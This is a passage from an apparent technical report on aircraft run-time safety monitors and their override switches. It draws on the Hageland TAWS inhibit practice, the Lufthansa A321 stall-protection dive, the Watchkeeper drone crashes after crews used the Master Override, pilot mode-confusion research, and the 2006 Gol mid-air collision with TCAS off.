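On Hageland's aircraft, a pilot pressed a switch once to inhibit the alerts and had to press it again to restore them. The company had no guidance on when to restore them. Some pilots did so during the descent, some after landing, and others as soon as they had passed the terrain that caused the alerts. One pilot thought she had once boarded an aircraft with the alerts already inhibited, presumably by the previous pilot.

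This kind of task relies on what psychologists call *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something later. The NTSB cites research showing that pilots often forget such tasks when they are busy, interrupted or not reminded. A lamp on the panel lit up while the alerts were inhibited. Hageland's managers considered it hard to ignore, but the NTSB was less confident, because pilots who see a lamp lit on most flights may stop looking at it. A self-test before each flight would also have revealed an inhibited system, but Hageland required the test only before the first flight of the day.

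After the accident, Hageland added a step to its approach and landing checklist for restoring the alerts. The NTSB made two relevant recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator:

- A-18-14 asks the FAA to work with operators on reducing nuisance alerts, and on procedures for when pilots should test, inhibit and restore the warnings.
- A-18-15 asks it to change the equipment standard so that warnings cannot remain inhibited indefinitely if the pilot forgets them.

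The second recommendation seems stronger, since it would still work when the pilot is too busy to follow a procedure. But the aircraft may not be in a suitable state when the monitor automatically comes back on. This matters mainly for a monitor that can take the controls, rather than one that only warns.

The FAA responded to A-18-14 with a notice to operators, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*, which warns about distraction and complacency from routine use of the inhibit switch. The notice also recommends that operators review their training, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts*.

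The FAA had also changed the threshold. RTCA (2020), an American standards organisation whose committee discussed the Alaskan crashes, gives the newer en-route alerting height for Class B equipment as 500 feet. This matches the legal minimum but applies only to new models. An aircraft cruising at exactly 500 feet will still trigger an alert whenever the ground rises a little, so some pilots will probably keep switching the warnings off.

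### Manoeuvres the monitor would forbid

Some tasks require what a monitor is designed to prevent. Aerial refuelling requires physical contact between two aircraft, and close formation flight may require a pilot to be nearer to the leader than the monitor's minimum distance. Landing requires a descent to the ground, which a monitor can allow only if it can distinguish a landing from a collision course. The manufacturer of Hageland's TAWS provided the inhibit switch for such landings, so that pilots could use airports missing from the system's database without nuisance warnings. It advised against inhibiting the alerts in normal operations.

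Designers can handle such tasks without giving the operator anything to remember. Auto GCAS blocks recoveries during refuelling and landing, and can resume protection when the phase ends. It also blocks them at very low speed, where the manoeuvre might not work, and must alert the pilot when it does. For deliberate low flying, its "min" mode shrinks the buffers and leaves the rest of the protection in place.

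These methods work only for tasks that the designers anticipated and that the aircraft can detect. For anything else, the operator has to use the general off switch or abandon the task. The next section describes the operational reasons that crews of the Watchkeeper, a British Army drone, had for overriding its protections.

### When the monitor has bad information

A monitor with faulty sensors can endanger the aircraft, and disabling it may be the safest choice. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when its nose dropped and it began to descend. The interim report by BFU (2015), Germany's air accident investigation bureau, traces the descent to the aircraft's stall protection.

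A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack becomes too high. The A321's protection prevents this by lowering the nose if the measured angle passes a limit. The limit is lower at higher speeds, measured relative to the speed of sound. On this flight the protection went wrong in several steps:

1. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze during the climb and kept reporting about 4.5 degrees, whatever the aircraft did.
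2. As the A321 flew faster, the limit fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading.
3. With the autopilot on, the protection allows one extra degree before it activates, so at first nothing happened.
4. The co-pilot noticed an odd speed indication and switched off the autopilot. This removed the extra degree, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down.

Normally the measured angle falls as the nose drops, and the protection stops pushing, but here the reading could not fall, so the protection kept pushing. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot went off, the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

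The third sensor still worked. The flight control computers compare the three sensors and reject one that differs too much from the average. Because the two frozen sensors gave similar readings, the computers rejected the working one.

The crew had therefore stopped the descent with the protection still on, but the commander had to keep pulling the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew's handbook had no procedure for this, so they exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The crew followed the technicians' first suggestion and turned off the data unit connected to the third sensor, the one that worked. This changed nothing, and they turned it on again. Almost 54 minutes after levelling off, they turned off the unit for one of the frozen sensors. The flight controls then changed to a mode without the stall protection. The commander could stop pulling, and the autopilot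 worked again. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

Disabling the protection could be more urgent on another flight. Airbus warned operators that frozen sensors could cause a nose-down movement that even a full pull on the stick might not stop. This is probably because a full pull commands the highest angle of attack the system allows, which was 5.8 degrees when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. That maximum falls as speed rises. If it falls below the frozen reading, the protection will keep lowering the nose however hard the pilot pulls.

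Airbus told crews that if this happened, they should turn off two of the three data units to disable the protection. In December 2014 the European Aviation Safety Agency made the procedure mandatory. FAA (2015) required a similar emergency procedure for the larger A330 and A340.

Crews need a way to disable a monitor even if it is designed to detect bad sensors and withdraw, because that check can fail. Auto GCAS is required to have such a check, since with a failed navigation system it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The A321 had one too, but it rejected the wrong sensor. A simpler way to disable the monitor would have helped the A321's crew, who had to work out which data unit to turn off while holding the aircraft level by hand. Their solution also left them in a mode that keeps only some of the aircraft's other protections.

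### Switching off for a test

Test crews may disable a monitor because its interventions would spoil the test. For example, the 1995 comfort study for Auto GCAS depended on pilots choosing when to pull up. If an automatic recovery had come first, the test would not have shown when the pilot would have pulled up.

Engineers may also want to count a monitor's nuisance activations before they let it control an aircraft. NASA did something similar in the 61 flights mentioned earlier, in which the monitors logged their recommendations but could not act on them. This is a safe way to find gross faults, but ruling out rare ones takes many flight hours. To be 95% confident that nuisance activations happen less than once per 10,000 hours, a team needs about 30,000 hours without one. Most new monitors will enter service with far less evidence, so their operators will discover the true rate during use.

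Testing also makes switching the monitor off routine for the crew. On Have Leash, the crew would switch it off after every test point, which creates many chances to forget a step or to switch it back on when the aircraft is in a bad position.

### Rules on who may disable what

American rules vary widely in how much freedom they give operators to disable safety functions. Hageland's pilots had wide discretion. According to Anchorage Daily News, the FAA does not require pilots to use TAWS under visual flight rules. For the A330 and A340, by contrast, the FAA required manuals to include a procedure for countering a faulty protection.

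Section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers alerts in large transport aeroplanes, requires designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts. They must also give the crew a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert, such as its sound, if the alerting system has failed and the alert is interfering with safe flight. The control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could use it by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is suppressed. Hageland's Cessna was too small for this rule to apply, but its pilots' routine use of the inhibit switch is the kind of habit the rule is meant to prevent.

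The rules for Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position, are much stricter. On drones with built-in Remote ID, the operator must not be able to disable it, and the drone must not take off if it fails its Remote ID self-test. Remote ID does not control the drone, so it can't cause a dive as the A321's protection did. It also mainly serves people other than the operator, so the operator might prefer to turn it off if the rules allowed it.

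This second point also applies to some run-time monitors. Auto GCAS protects the pilot, so a pilot who turns it off takes on much of the risk personally. A drone's geofence mainly protects people on the ground, and the remote pilot is safe whether or not it is on. The case for restricting the off switch is therefore stronger for a geofence, though a geofence with a faulty position sensor could still send a drone somewhere dangerous.

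The FAA's planned Part 108 rule, for drones flown beyond their operators' sight, would be an obvious place to settle who may disable such monitors. The rule was apparently still pending in late 2026, when Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* described delivery companies as expanding ahead of it.

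## What else changes when monitors are overridden: the Watchkeeper crashes

An override should only let an aircraft continue when a monitor would have stopped it, but it can change other things too. Two British Watchkeeper surveillance drones crashed, in October 2014 and November 2015, after their crews overrode the automatic checks that abort a bad landing. In each case, the onboard computer then registered a touchdown while the drone was still in the air, and pushed its nose down.

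Watchkeeper is a drone with a wingspan of 11 metres and a weight of up to 500 kg, built by a group of companies led by Thales UK. The crew send commands from a ground station but can't move the control surfaces directly. One onboard computer flies the approach, checks it for problems and works out when the drone has landed. The checks act as a run-time monitor, and the backup manoeuvre is a go-around, in which the drone climbs away so the crew can try again.

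### How a Watchkeeper lands

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), on the second crash, describes the landing in detail:

1. At the *connect point*, the last waypoint of the route, the computer lowers the flaps, turns on two laser altimeters and steers the drone onto a 3-degree descent path.
2. At least 1,200 metres from touchdown, the computer gives priority to holding that path. It turns off its normal flight envelope protection and aborts the landing if the drone strays too far from the path.
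3. At the *underrun point*, between 500 and 2,000 metres from touchdown, it uses the laser altimeters to correct the GPS height.
4. At 7 metres above the runway, it halves the angle of descent and lines the drone up with the runway.
5. At 1 metre, it opens the *ground touch window*, a period in which it looks for signs of touchdown.
6. After touchdown, it moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down, so that the nose wheel grips the runway. A cable then stops the drone.

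Watchkeeper has no switch on its main wheels to detect touchdown. A prototype had one, but Thales removed it because similar switches had failed on an older drone, the Hermes 450, and rough airstrips could damage them. Watchkeeper does have a switch on its nose wheel, which stops the radar and the targeting laser from operating on the ground, but the landing software does not use it.

Instead, the software infers touchdown from the drone's motion. It calculates

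touch value = vertical acceleration − pitch rate

and registers a touchdown if the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second. The acceleration is in metres per second squared and is zero in steady flight. The pitch rate is in degrees per second and is negative when the nose is dropping. In a real landing the runway pushes the drone up while the nose drops, so the touch value is high.

However, a sharp enough drop of the nose can pass this test in mid-air. If the nose drops at 12 degrees per second while the acceleration is −4, the touch value is −4 + 12 = 8. The software applies the test only while the ground touch window is open, which should prevent such mistakes.

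### The aborts and their overrides

The Defence Safety Authority lists 21 reasons for aborting a landing, including the crew's own abort button. Twelve have a specific override, which the crew can select before the approach. These are the main ones:

| Reason for the abort | Specific override |
|---|---|
| The drone is too far above or below the descent path | "Ground Proximity" |
| The drone seems too close to the ground before the underrun point | "Altitude Deviation" |
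| A laser altimeter fails, or the two disagree | "Altitude Difference" |
| GPS or landing radar data is inaccurate, or the radar data is invalid | One for each type of fault, with some shared |
| The landing sequence takes too long after the ground touch window opens | None |
| The drone bounces too hard, or its airspeed is wrong | None |
| The crew press the abort button | None |

The names in the first two rows are the wrong way round because a known fault swapped the two overrides. A crew who wanted to ignore a false ground-proximity alarm therefore had to select "Altitude Deviation". The crew's checklists gave the right selection for landing in low cloud, and the inquiry did not list the swap among the factors in the second crash. But a crew who chose by name would have disabled the check on the descent path and left the false alarm in place.

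The *Master Override* blocks every abort except the crew's own. Thales recommended it for cases where a go-around would increase the risk to life. The checks still run and the crew still see warnings, but the computer continues the landing. Selecting it is closer to disabling a monitor than to overriding a single decision, because the crew do so before they know which problems the computer will find.

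The Master Override also changes how the computer detects touchdown. If the laser altimeters fail or disagree after the underrun point, the computer rejects both and opens the ground touch window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. This allows for errors in the GPS height, which might otherwise prevent the window from opening. But in still air, a Watchkeeper takes roughly 18 seconds to descend the last 20 metres and less than two seconds to descend the last metre, so there is much more time for a gust to trigger a false touchdown detection.

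### WK031: the window opens at 20 metres

Watchkeeper WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* identifies the crew as civilians from UAV Tactical Systems, a joint venture that makes the drone. They had selected the Master Override as a precaution against the weather.

Reflections from the wet runway probably confused the laser altimeters. The computer would have aborted the landing when it detected the problem, but the override was on, so it rejected both altimeters and opened the window at 20 metres. A gust then moved the drone sharply enough to pass the touchdown test.

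FlightGlobal reports that WK031 was still 10 to 15 feet up when the computer treated it as landed. IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* gives a height of about 20 metres, which may be where the window opened. The computer can't begin its post-landing actions until the drone descends to 7 metres, so a false touchdown higher up has no visible effect at first. According to IBTimes UK, the crew received no alert, and investigators found that the manufacturer had given too little information about the override.

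In February 2015 the investigators sent safety advice about the software to the Ministry of Defence team responsible for Watchkeeper. The team treated the fault as a question of the drone's capability rather than safety. It reasoned that a drone with this fault would probably crash on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and that the weather conditions were unlikely to recur.

Thales suggested several changes that June, including better altimeters, a physical wheel sensor, and removing or modifying the touchdown test when the Master Override is on. Nobody made the changes; the Ministry team was waiting for the inquiry's report, and Thales was waiting for the team's instructions. The Army had already resumed flying in March. The government published *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) only in August 2016, nine months after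 the second crash.

### WK006: a landing at 325 feet

On 2 November 2015 an Army crew flew WK006 from Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, to give two newly qualified operators practice. Fog and low cloud covered the airfield. When the crew came to land that afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet and the landing radar beside the runway had failed, so the drone had to rely on GPS.

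Before the first approach, the crew selected "Altitude Deviation", as their checklist advised for low cloud. At the connect point, more than 300 feet up, the laser altimeters picked up reflections from the cloud and read less than a metre. The computer opened the ground touch window, then aborted the approach when the landing sequence did not finish within 2.8 seconds.

On the second approach, the lasers again read less than a metre. This time the drone also pitched down sharply to reach its descent path, and the computer registered a touchdown followed by a bounce. The time limit expired again, and the computer aborted the landing.

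Both times the crew saw the message "Land Status Timeout". No specific override covers that abort, so only the Master Override could stop it from happening again. The crew selected it less than three minutes after the second abort. The records of the third approach show what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 362 feet | At the connect point, the lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the window opened |
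| 61 | Between 362 and 325 feet | The drone pitched down to reach its descent path, and the computer registered a touchdown and a bounce |
| 59 | Between 362 and 325 feet | The time limit expired, but the Master Override blocked the abort |
| 58 | 325 feet | The computer registered the end of the bounce and recorded the drone as on the ground |
| 22 | 136 feet | The lasers gave inconsistent readings, and the Master Override blocked another abort; the computer rejected both lasers |
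| Under 2 | 23 feet | The computer began the final landing manoeuvre, then immediately the post-landing actions |
| 0 | Ground | The drone hit the runway about 35 degrees nose down |

WK031 crashed because its window opened at 20 metres, but false laser readings had opened WK006's window at about 360 feet, well before the 20-metre rule could matter. The computer rejected the lasers 36 seconds after recording the drone as on the ground. This did not cancel the record, and the computer acted on it as soon as the drone reached 23 feet.

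Nobody was hurt, but the drone was beyond economical repair. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) puts its value at £1 million.

### Would an abort have saved WK006?

An abort would very probably have saved the drone on the third approach. Any abort resets the record of touchdown to "in air". About seven minutes before the false touchdown that led to the crash, the computer had registered another one on the second approach, and the abort cleared it. The Master Override therefore prevented both the go-around and the reset.

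The panel also concluded that without the overrides, ground proximity would have triggered an abort on all three approaches. The crew had suppressed that abort first with "Altitude Deviation" and then also with the Master Override. The third approach thus continued past three automatic checks that could have ended it: ground proximity, the time limit and the comparison of the laser readings.

The crew could still have aborted by hand for almost a minute after the computer recorded the drone as on the ground. "Land Status Timeout" appeared on their screens again, and "Air Jump", the software's name for a bounce, appeared briefly. But they had selected the Master Override to ignore the timeout, so its return may not have alarmed them. To recognise the danger, they would have needed to know that a bounce message at 300 feet meant the computer had registered a touchdown.

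A go-around would have given the crew time to wait or ask for advice, since WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. It would not have solved the underlying problem, because another approach through the same cloud could have failed in the same way.

### Causes and contributory factors

The panel defined a causal factor as one that led directly to the accident, alone or in combination with others. It found three:

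- The software used the laser height at the connect point to open the ground touch window.
- There was cloud at the connect point.
- The software's logic was flawed, because it could register a landing and begin post-landing actions in the air.

Using the lasers at the connect point is hard to defend. Their manufacturer gave an effective range of up to 50 metres, and the drone normally passed the connect point at about 110 metres, so any plausible reading there was likely to come from something other than the ground. The computer also had height readings from GPS and air pressure, but did not compare the laser readings with them there.

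The panel classed selecting the Master Override as one of 11 contributory factors, meaning factors that made the accident more likely. It separately listed the decision-making that led to the "premature" selection. Other contributory factors included flying when low cloud was forecast, repeatedly trying to land in it, and the sharp pitch-down at the connect point.

The override could arguably count as a cause under the panel's own definition, because without it the third approach would have ended in an abort, like the previous two. But the panel's classification usefully emphasizes the software. A crew can reasonably expect an override to carry some risk of a bad landing, but not to let the computer treat a drone at 325 feet as if it were on the runway.

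### Why the override seemed reasonable

Before this flight, crews routinely selected the "Altitude Deviation" override in low cloud, following a procedure in the checklists, but did not routinely use the Master Override. The panel found that normal use of the low-cloud procedure led this crew to expect a safe landing at the first attempt. They had planned before take-off to use it, so they began their first approach with one protection already off.

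The drone's documents encouraged this confidence. The technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, and the official operating limits did not restrict landing in cloud or poor visibility. Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own landings at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the Army crews at Boscombe Down or the Ministry's airworthiness authority.

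The crew also felt some pressure to land. Their runway slot ended at 4 p.m., darkness was approaching and they had little practice landing in the dark. However, the Defence Safety Authority noted that no other aircraft was due, so the airfield would most likely have extended the slot. The crew were allowed to work until about 7 p.m.

An authorising officer was in the ground station and discussed the problem with the crew, but did not put on a headset. The panel found that he had no specific training for the role on Watchkeeper, and counted this as a contributory factor. The flying supervisor was not qualified on the drone and learned of the problem only when the aircraft crashed. Because records were poor, the panel could not establish how much recent practice the captain and the authorising officer had, but it thought they were unlikely to have completed the required emergency training.

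Better training might have persuaded the crew to wait, but it would not necessarily have taught them about the false touchdown, because the documents did not explain the landing logic in enough detail. Even with the manufacturers' help, the panel did not understand the software well enough to rule out other ways the same failure could happen.

### Recommendations

The panel's main recommendation was to change the software so that it could not register a touchdown or begin post-landing actions in the air. It also asked the Ministry team to:

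- review every circumstance in which the software could register a false touchdown;
- review the risks from false laser readings;
- advise crews on planning routes that avoid a sharp pitch-down at the connect point;
- include a full description of the control logic in the drone's documents;
- set limits on cloud and visibility, based on tests, and remove the "all-weather" description.

For the crews, it recommended proper training for authorising officers, and that operators follow the checklists unless they have an exceptional reason not to.

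The head of the Army had by then ordered Watchkeeper's transfer to Joint Helicopter Command, which had more aviation experience. But the software fault remained when the inquiry reported in 2016, almost two years after WK031 crashed. The Defence Safety Authority (2019) investigated another Watchkeeper, WK042, which was lost in February 2017, and told its panel to look for similarities with both earlier crashes.

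### Why "off" needs its own hazard analysis

Watchkeeper's monitor shared sensors with the functions it was protecting. The crew of WK006 were right that a ground-proximity alarm at 360 feet would be false. But the laser readings behind the alarm also went to the touchdown software, and the override didn't stop them. A nuisance activation may therefore come from bad data that other functions are still using. Before allowing an override, designers need to check which other functions use those data.

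They also need to trace what normally happens after an intervention. On Watchkeeper, an abort ended the approach and cleared the record of touchdown. The designers of the Master Override blocked the abort without providing another way to clear the record. Other aircraft have similar links. For example, disarming a Phoenix Wings Orca delivery drone also disabled its parachute, as a later section describes.

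STPA, the hazard analysis used for Have Leash, could expose such links if analysts treated selecting an override as a separate command. They would ask what every connected function does if the monitor finds a problem but the flight continues. For Watchkeeper, they would have traced the landing sequence past each blocked abort, with the false sensor readings still present. Test landings in good weather would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because both crashes required a false height reading and a sudden movement at the wrong time.

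The analysis would also help to choose a remedy. After WK031, the Ministry team considered a repeat of that day's weather unlikely, but a different sequence of events led to the same nose-down command in WK006. A comparison with GPS height would have shown that WK006 was still at 325 feet when its system registered a landing. It might not have saved WK031, which was so close to the runway that an ordinary GPS error could have hidden the mistake. A reliable switch on the main wheels could have blocked the command in both cases, though designers would have to solve the problems that led Thales to remove it.

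## How mode confusion and automation surprise are studied in pilots and operators

A flight recorder can show which mode a system was in, but not which mode the operator thought it was in. For example, the records of the Watchkeeper WK006 show that the message "Air Jump" appeared, but not how the crew interpreted it.

Researchers have to infer what mode a pilot believes the automation is in, so they ask pilots about past surprises, stage mode changes in simulators, track where pilots look, and reconstruct accidents. Much of this research concerns airline pilots and their autopilots. It is relevant to run-time assurance (RTA) because an autopilot, like a run-time monitor, can change what an aircraft does without a new command from the pilot.

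### Asking pilots what surprised them

In the late 1980s, a researcher named Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots whether the automation still did things that surprised them. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it did. About 20% agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand.

Such ratings show that surprises are common, but not what they consist of. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, therefore asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe particular cases involving the flight management system, a computer with many modes that can fly a whole programmed route. They sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies.

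The largest group of problems concerned the modes that control climbs and descents. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew didn't update the cruise altitude in the computer, so the aircraft didn't start descending at the planned point. By the time they had worked out why, the aircraft had slowed from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

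Another 28 reports described mode changes that the automation made by itself. Most often, the pilot had set the autopilot to climb or descend at a fixed rate, and the autopilot switched modes because the airspeed was leaving its target range. This is a protective intervention, much like that of a run-time monitor. The rate of climb or descent could suddenly change by a large amount, and the displays seemed to make the change hard to follow.

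Six reports described an approach mode that the pilots couldn't leave. In one of them, a controller asked the crew to stop descending and turn left 90 degrees. The crew tried two other modes, neither of which would engage, and finally turned off all the automatic flight systems. Mode confusion can therefore be a cause of switching automation off as well as a result.

Pilots with more experience rated their own understanding higher. Only 28% of pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the 737-300 disagreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand, compared with 67% of those with more hours. In a test published in 2017, researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour by the automation. Between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the case, and their scores were unrelated to flying experience or experience with automation.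 Pilots may therefore grow more confident about the automation without understanding it much better.

Only 15% of the pilots Sarter and Woods contacted replied, and those with a memorable incident to report may have been the most likely to reply. The replies are useful as a list of what can go wrong, but the counts are poor evidence of how often it does. A questionnaire also misses any confusion that the pilot never noticed.

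Incident reports have similar limits. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, which can be very specific. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes one from a Boeing 757 captain that gives the altitude the first officer selected on the autopilot panel after the crew received their approach clearance. Researchers who reviewed the ASRS database concluded that pilots get too little feedback about what the automation is doing vertically, which agrees with the largest group of problems in the 737-300 survey.

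As Sarter and Woods point out, ASRS analyses cover only incidents serious enough to threaten safety. Nobody knows how many crews had the same mode confusion and corrected it without writing a report, so researchers can't use the database to calculate how often it happens.

### Testing pilots in simulators

In a simulator, researchers know which mode the system is in and can see whether the pilot reacts when the mode changes. Sarter and Woods supplemented their survey by observing crews learning to fly a highly automated aircraft. From both studies, they concluded that pilots became proficient at standard tasks but had trouble tracking the system in certain situations, even after considerable experience on the line. They blamed this partly on interfaces that made it hard to see what the system was doing.

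Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported a more detailed experiment in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario containing events that made the automation hard to follow. The researchers recorded what the pilots did, tracked their eye movements, and tested their understanding of the automation.

The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at indications of the active modes. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Some pilots noticed a mode indication but didn't think through what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

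Scanning the instruments this way makes sense for most of a flight, because speed and altitude show whether the flight is going well now, while the mode mainly helps predict what the aircraft will do next. But pilots who scan this way may not notice that a monitor is off, because the only sign may be on the part of the display they check least.

Eye tracking shows where people look, but people can look at something without taking it in. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 experiment as evidence of this, and adds that operators can know about information they haven't looked at directly. A pilot might learn of a mode change from a colleague or from the way the aircraft moves. The paper recommends combining eye tracking with other measures, such as pilots' accounts and their use of the controls. The 2007 experiment did something similar.

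Airliners have two pilots, one of whom flies while the other monitors, but most research has tested individuals in the flying role, according to Jarvis (2017) in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*. Jarvis therefore tracked the eyes of complete Boeing 737 crews. The division of roles also matters for drones that have a remote pilot and a separate ground station operator, as NASA's did, because each might assume that the other is watching the safety monitor's status.

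Simulator pilots also know that researchers are watching, and they face more unusual events in an hour than they would in weeks of ordinary flying, so we can't assume their error rates apply to real flights. Still, being watched should make pilots more careful, yet they missed many mode changes.

### Two explanations for the surprises

Researchers disagree about why automation surprises happen, and therefore about how to prevent them. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares two explanations using a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots.

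Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model of operator complacency in 2010. When automation works well for a long time, operators come to trust it too much and check it less, so they fail to notice when it does something wrong. The model compares how operators divide their attention with an ideal way of dividing it, and the remedy is to make operators less prone to complacency.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed the second explanation in 2016. They argue that pilots interpret what they see in light of what they already believe is happening. Pilots may overlook signs that don't fit, until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore and they have to revise their beliefs. The signs are often ambiguous, and pilots have other goals to balance. This explanation attributes more of the problem to the complexity of the system and the situation. The remedies include clearer displays and training with ambiguous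 information.

The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 200 pilots, 180 described an event. De Boer and Dekker then compared the answers to three questions with what each model seemed to predict.

| Question | Prediction if overtrust is to blame | Prediction if pilots are making sense of a complex system | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
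| Did you trust the automation less afterwards? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a loss in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% discovered it themselves, 7% through an alert, and 5% through the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation in that situation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input, and 19% a lack of knowledge |

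De Boer and Dekker conclude that the second explanation fits better on all three questions, but each result has another plausible interpretation.

Pilots' trust may have stayed the same because they had experienced such surprises before. The same survey, reported in de Boer and Hurts's *Automation surprise*, suggests that pilots have about three automation surprises a year. The typical pilot in the sample made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per 110 flights. Someone who has flown for many years has probably already adjusted their trust, so one more surprise gives them little reason to change it.

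The result on who discovered the surprise is weaker still, because pilots could report only surprises they knew about, and they were asked for a moment when they had exclaimed at the automation. People who exclaim "What is it doing now?" have usually noticed the problem themselves. If overtrust sometimes stops pilots from noticing anything, the survey would miss those events.

The conclusion about causes depends on how we read "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker interpret it as a lack of understanding, since aviation systems rarely break. They are probably right about many cases, but "lack of knowledge" was a separate option on the form, and most of these pilots apparently didn't choose it. Some malfunctions are also real, such as the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa A321.

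De Boer and Dekker also calculate their percentages from different totals. The 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events, but the 12% for too much trust, which pilots mentioned 38 times, is a share of all 315 reasons. As a share of events, too much trust comes to 21%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots cited it about as often as too much trust.

Finally, the statistical tests compare the answers with an even spread across the options. Neither model predicts an even spread, so these tests can't show which one is right.

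The survey is therefore only modest evidence for the second explanation, and better evidence that surprises are common and mostly harmless. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. It is good for RTA that pilots usually recover from a surprise, but bad that they also get used to surprises that don't matter.

The two explanations are compatible. A pilot who trusts a system too much will check it less often, and a poor display makes each check less likely to reveal a problem. In the test of 202 pilots, understanding got worse as the automation became more complex, which supports the emphasis on complexity. Engineers can look for confusing modes before anyone flies the aircraft, as the next section describes, but it is hard to predict which pilots will be complacent.

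Neither explanation deals much with how well a pilot performs after the surprise. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) propose a model of that stage in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*. They distinguish surprise from startle and suggest that a startling event can significantly impair a pilot's performance. An operator who doesn't learn that a monitor is off until the aircraft is about to hit something may have to deal with both.

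### Fifty-five minutes without collision avoidance

On 29 September 2006, a Gol Airlines Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet collided over the Amazon at 37,000 feet. All 154 people on the Boeing died. The Legacy lost part of its left wingtip, but its crew landed at a military airfield with all seven people on board unhurt.

Both aircraft carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out whether a collision is likely. If so, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and it coordinates with the other aircraft so that the two aren't sent in the same direction. TCAS is a kind of run-time monitor, although the pilots must fly the escape manoeuvre themselves.

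The Legacy's transponder had gone into standby 55 minutes before the collision. This turned off the Legacy's TCAS and kept the Boeing's TCAS from detecting the aircraft, so neither unit gave a warning. The two aircraft closed at about 1,600 km/h, and there is no sign that either crew saw the other.

CENIPA's *Final Report* (2008), by Brazil's accident investigation centre, reconstructs what happened on the Legacy from cockpit recordings, flight data and radar:

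| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:51 | The crew have their last two-way contact with air traffic control |
| 19:02 | The transponder stops transmitting |
| 19:13 | The crew put away a laptop they have been using for landing and take-off calculations |
| 19:26 | Controllers make the first of seven unsuccessful calls to the Legacy |
| 19:39 | The captain leaves the cockpit for 16 minutes |
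| 19:48 | The co-pilot starts trying to reach air traffic control, and the crew make 19 calls without success |
| 19:56:54 | The aircraft collide |
| 19:59:13 | One pilot asks whether the TCAS is on, and the answer is that it is off |
| 19:59:50 | The transponder signal reappears on radar |

Investigators found no fault in the transponder, and both CENIPA and the American NTSB believe that someone switched it to standby by accident. They disagree about how. CENIPA suggests that the captain may have looked up the fuel page on a radio management unit, the small panel that also controls the transponder, and pressed the wrong button when leaving the page. It used a computer model of the cockpit to rule out the captain's foot. The NTSB replies in *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident* that pilots don't always use the footrest properly. It found that a pilot could rest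 comfortably with both feet on top of the footrest guards, where the right foot could touch the panel unnoticed. Both agencies agree that nobody can establish which of these happened.

The recordings also reveal a weakness of surveys and interviews. Both pilots told investigators that they had never noticed the transponder was off and had not switched it back on. But the cockpit recorder captured them discussing the TCAS, and just over half a minute later the traffic window opened on the co-pilot's screen and the transponder signal returned to radar. CENIPA concluded that the co-pilot had switched the transponder back on. Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, investigators would have reached a very different account from the interviews alone.

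If the Boeing had passed a few hundred metres to one side, the Legacy's crew might have landed without learning that their TCAS had been off. They would then have had no surprise to report to ASRS or in a survey.

### How the "off" state looked

With the transponder in standby, each pilot's main flight display showed "TCAS OFF" in small white letters. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) notes that the text didn't flash, came with no sound, and didn't have to be acknowledged by the pilots. If the TCAS had failed, the display would have shown "TCAS FAIL" in amber, the colour cockpits use for problems that may need action later.

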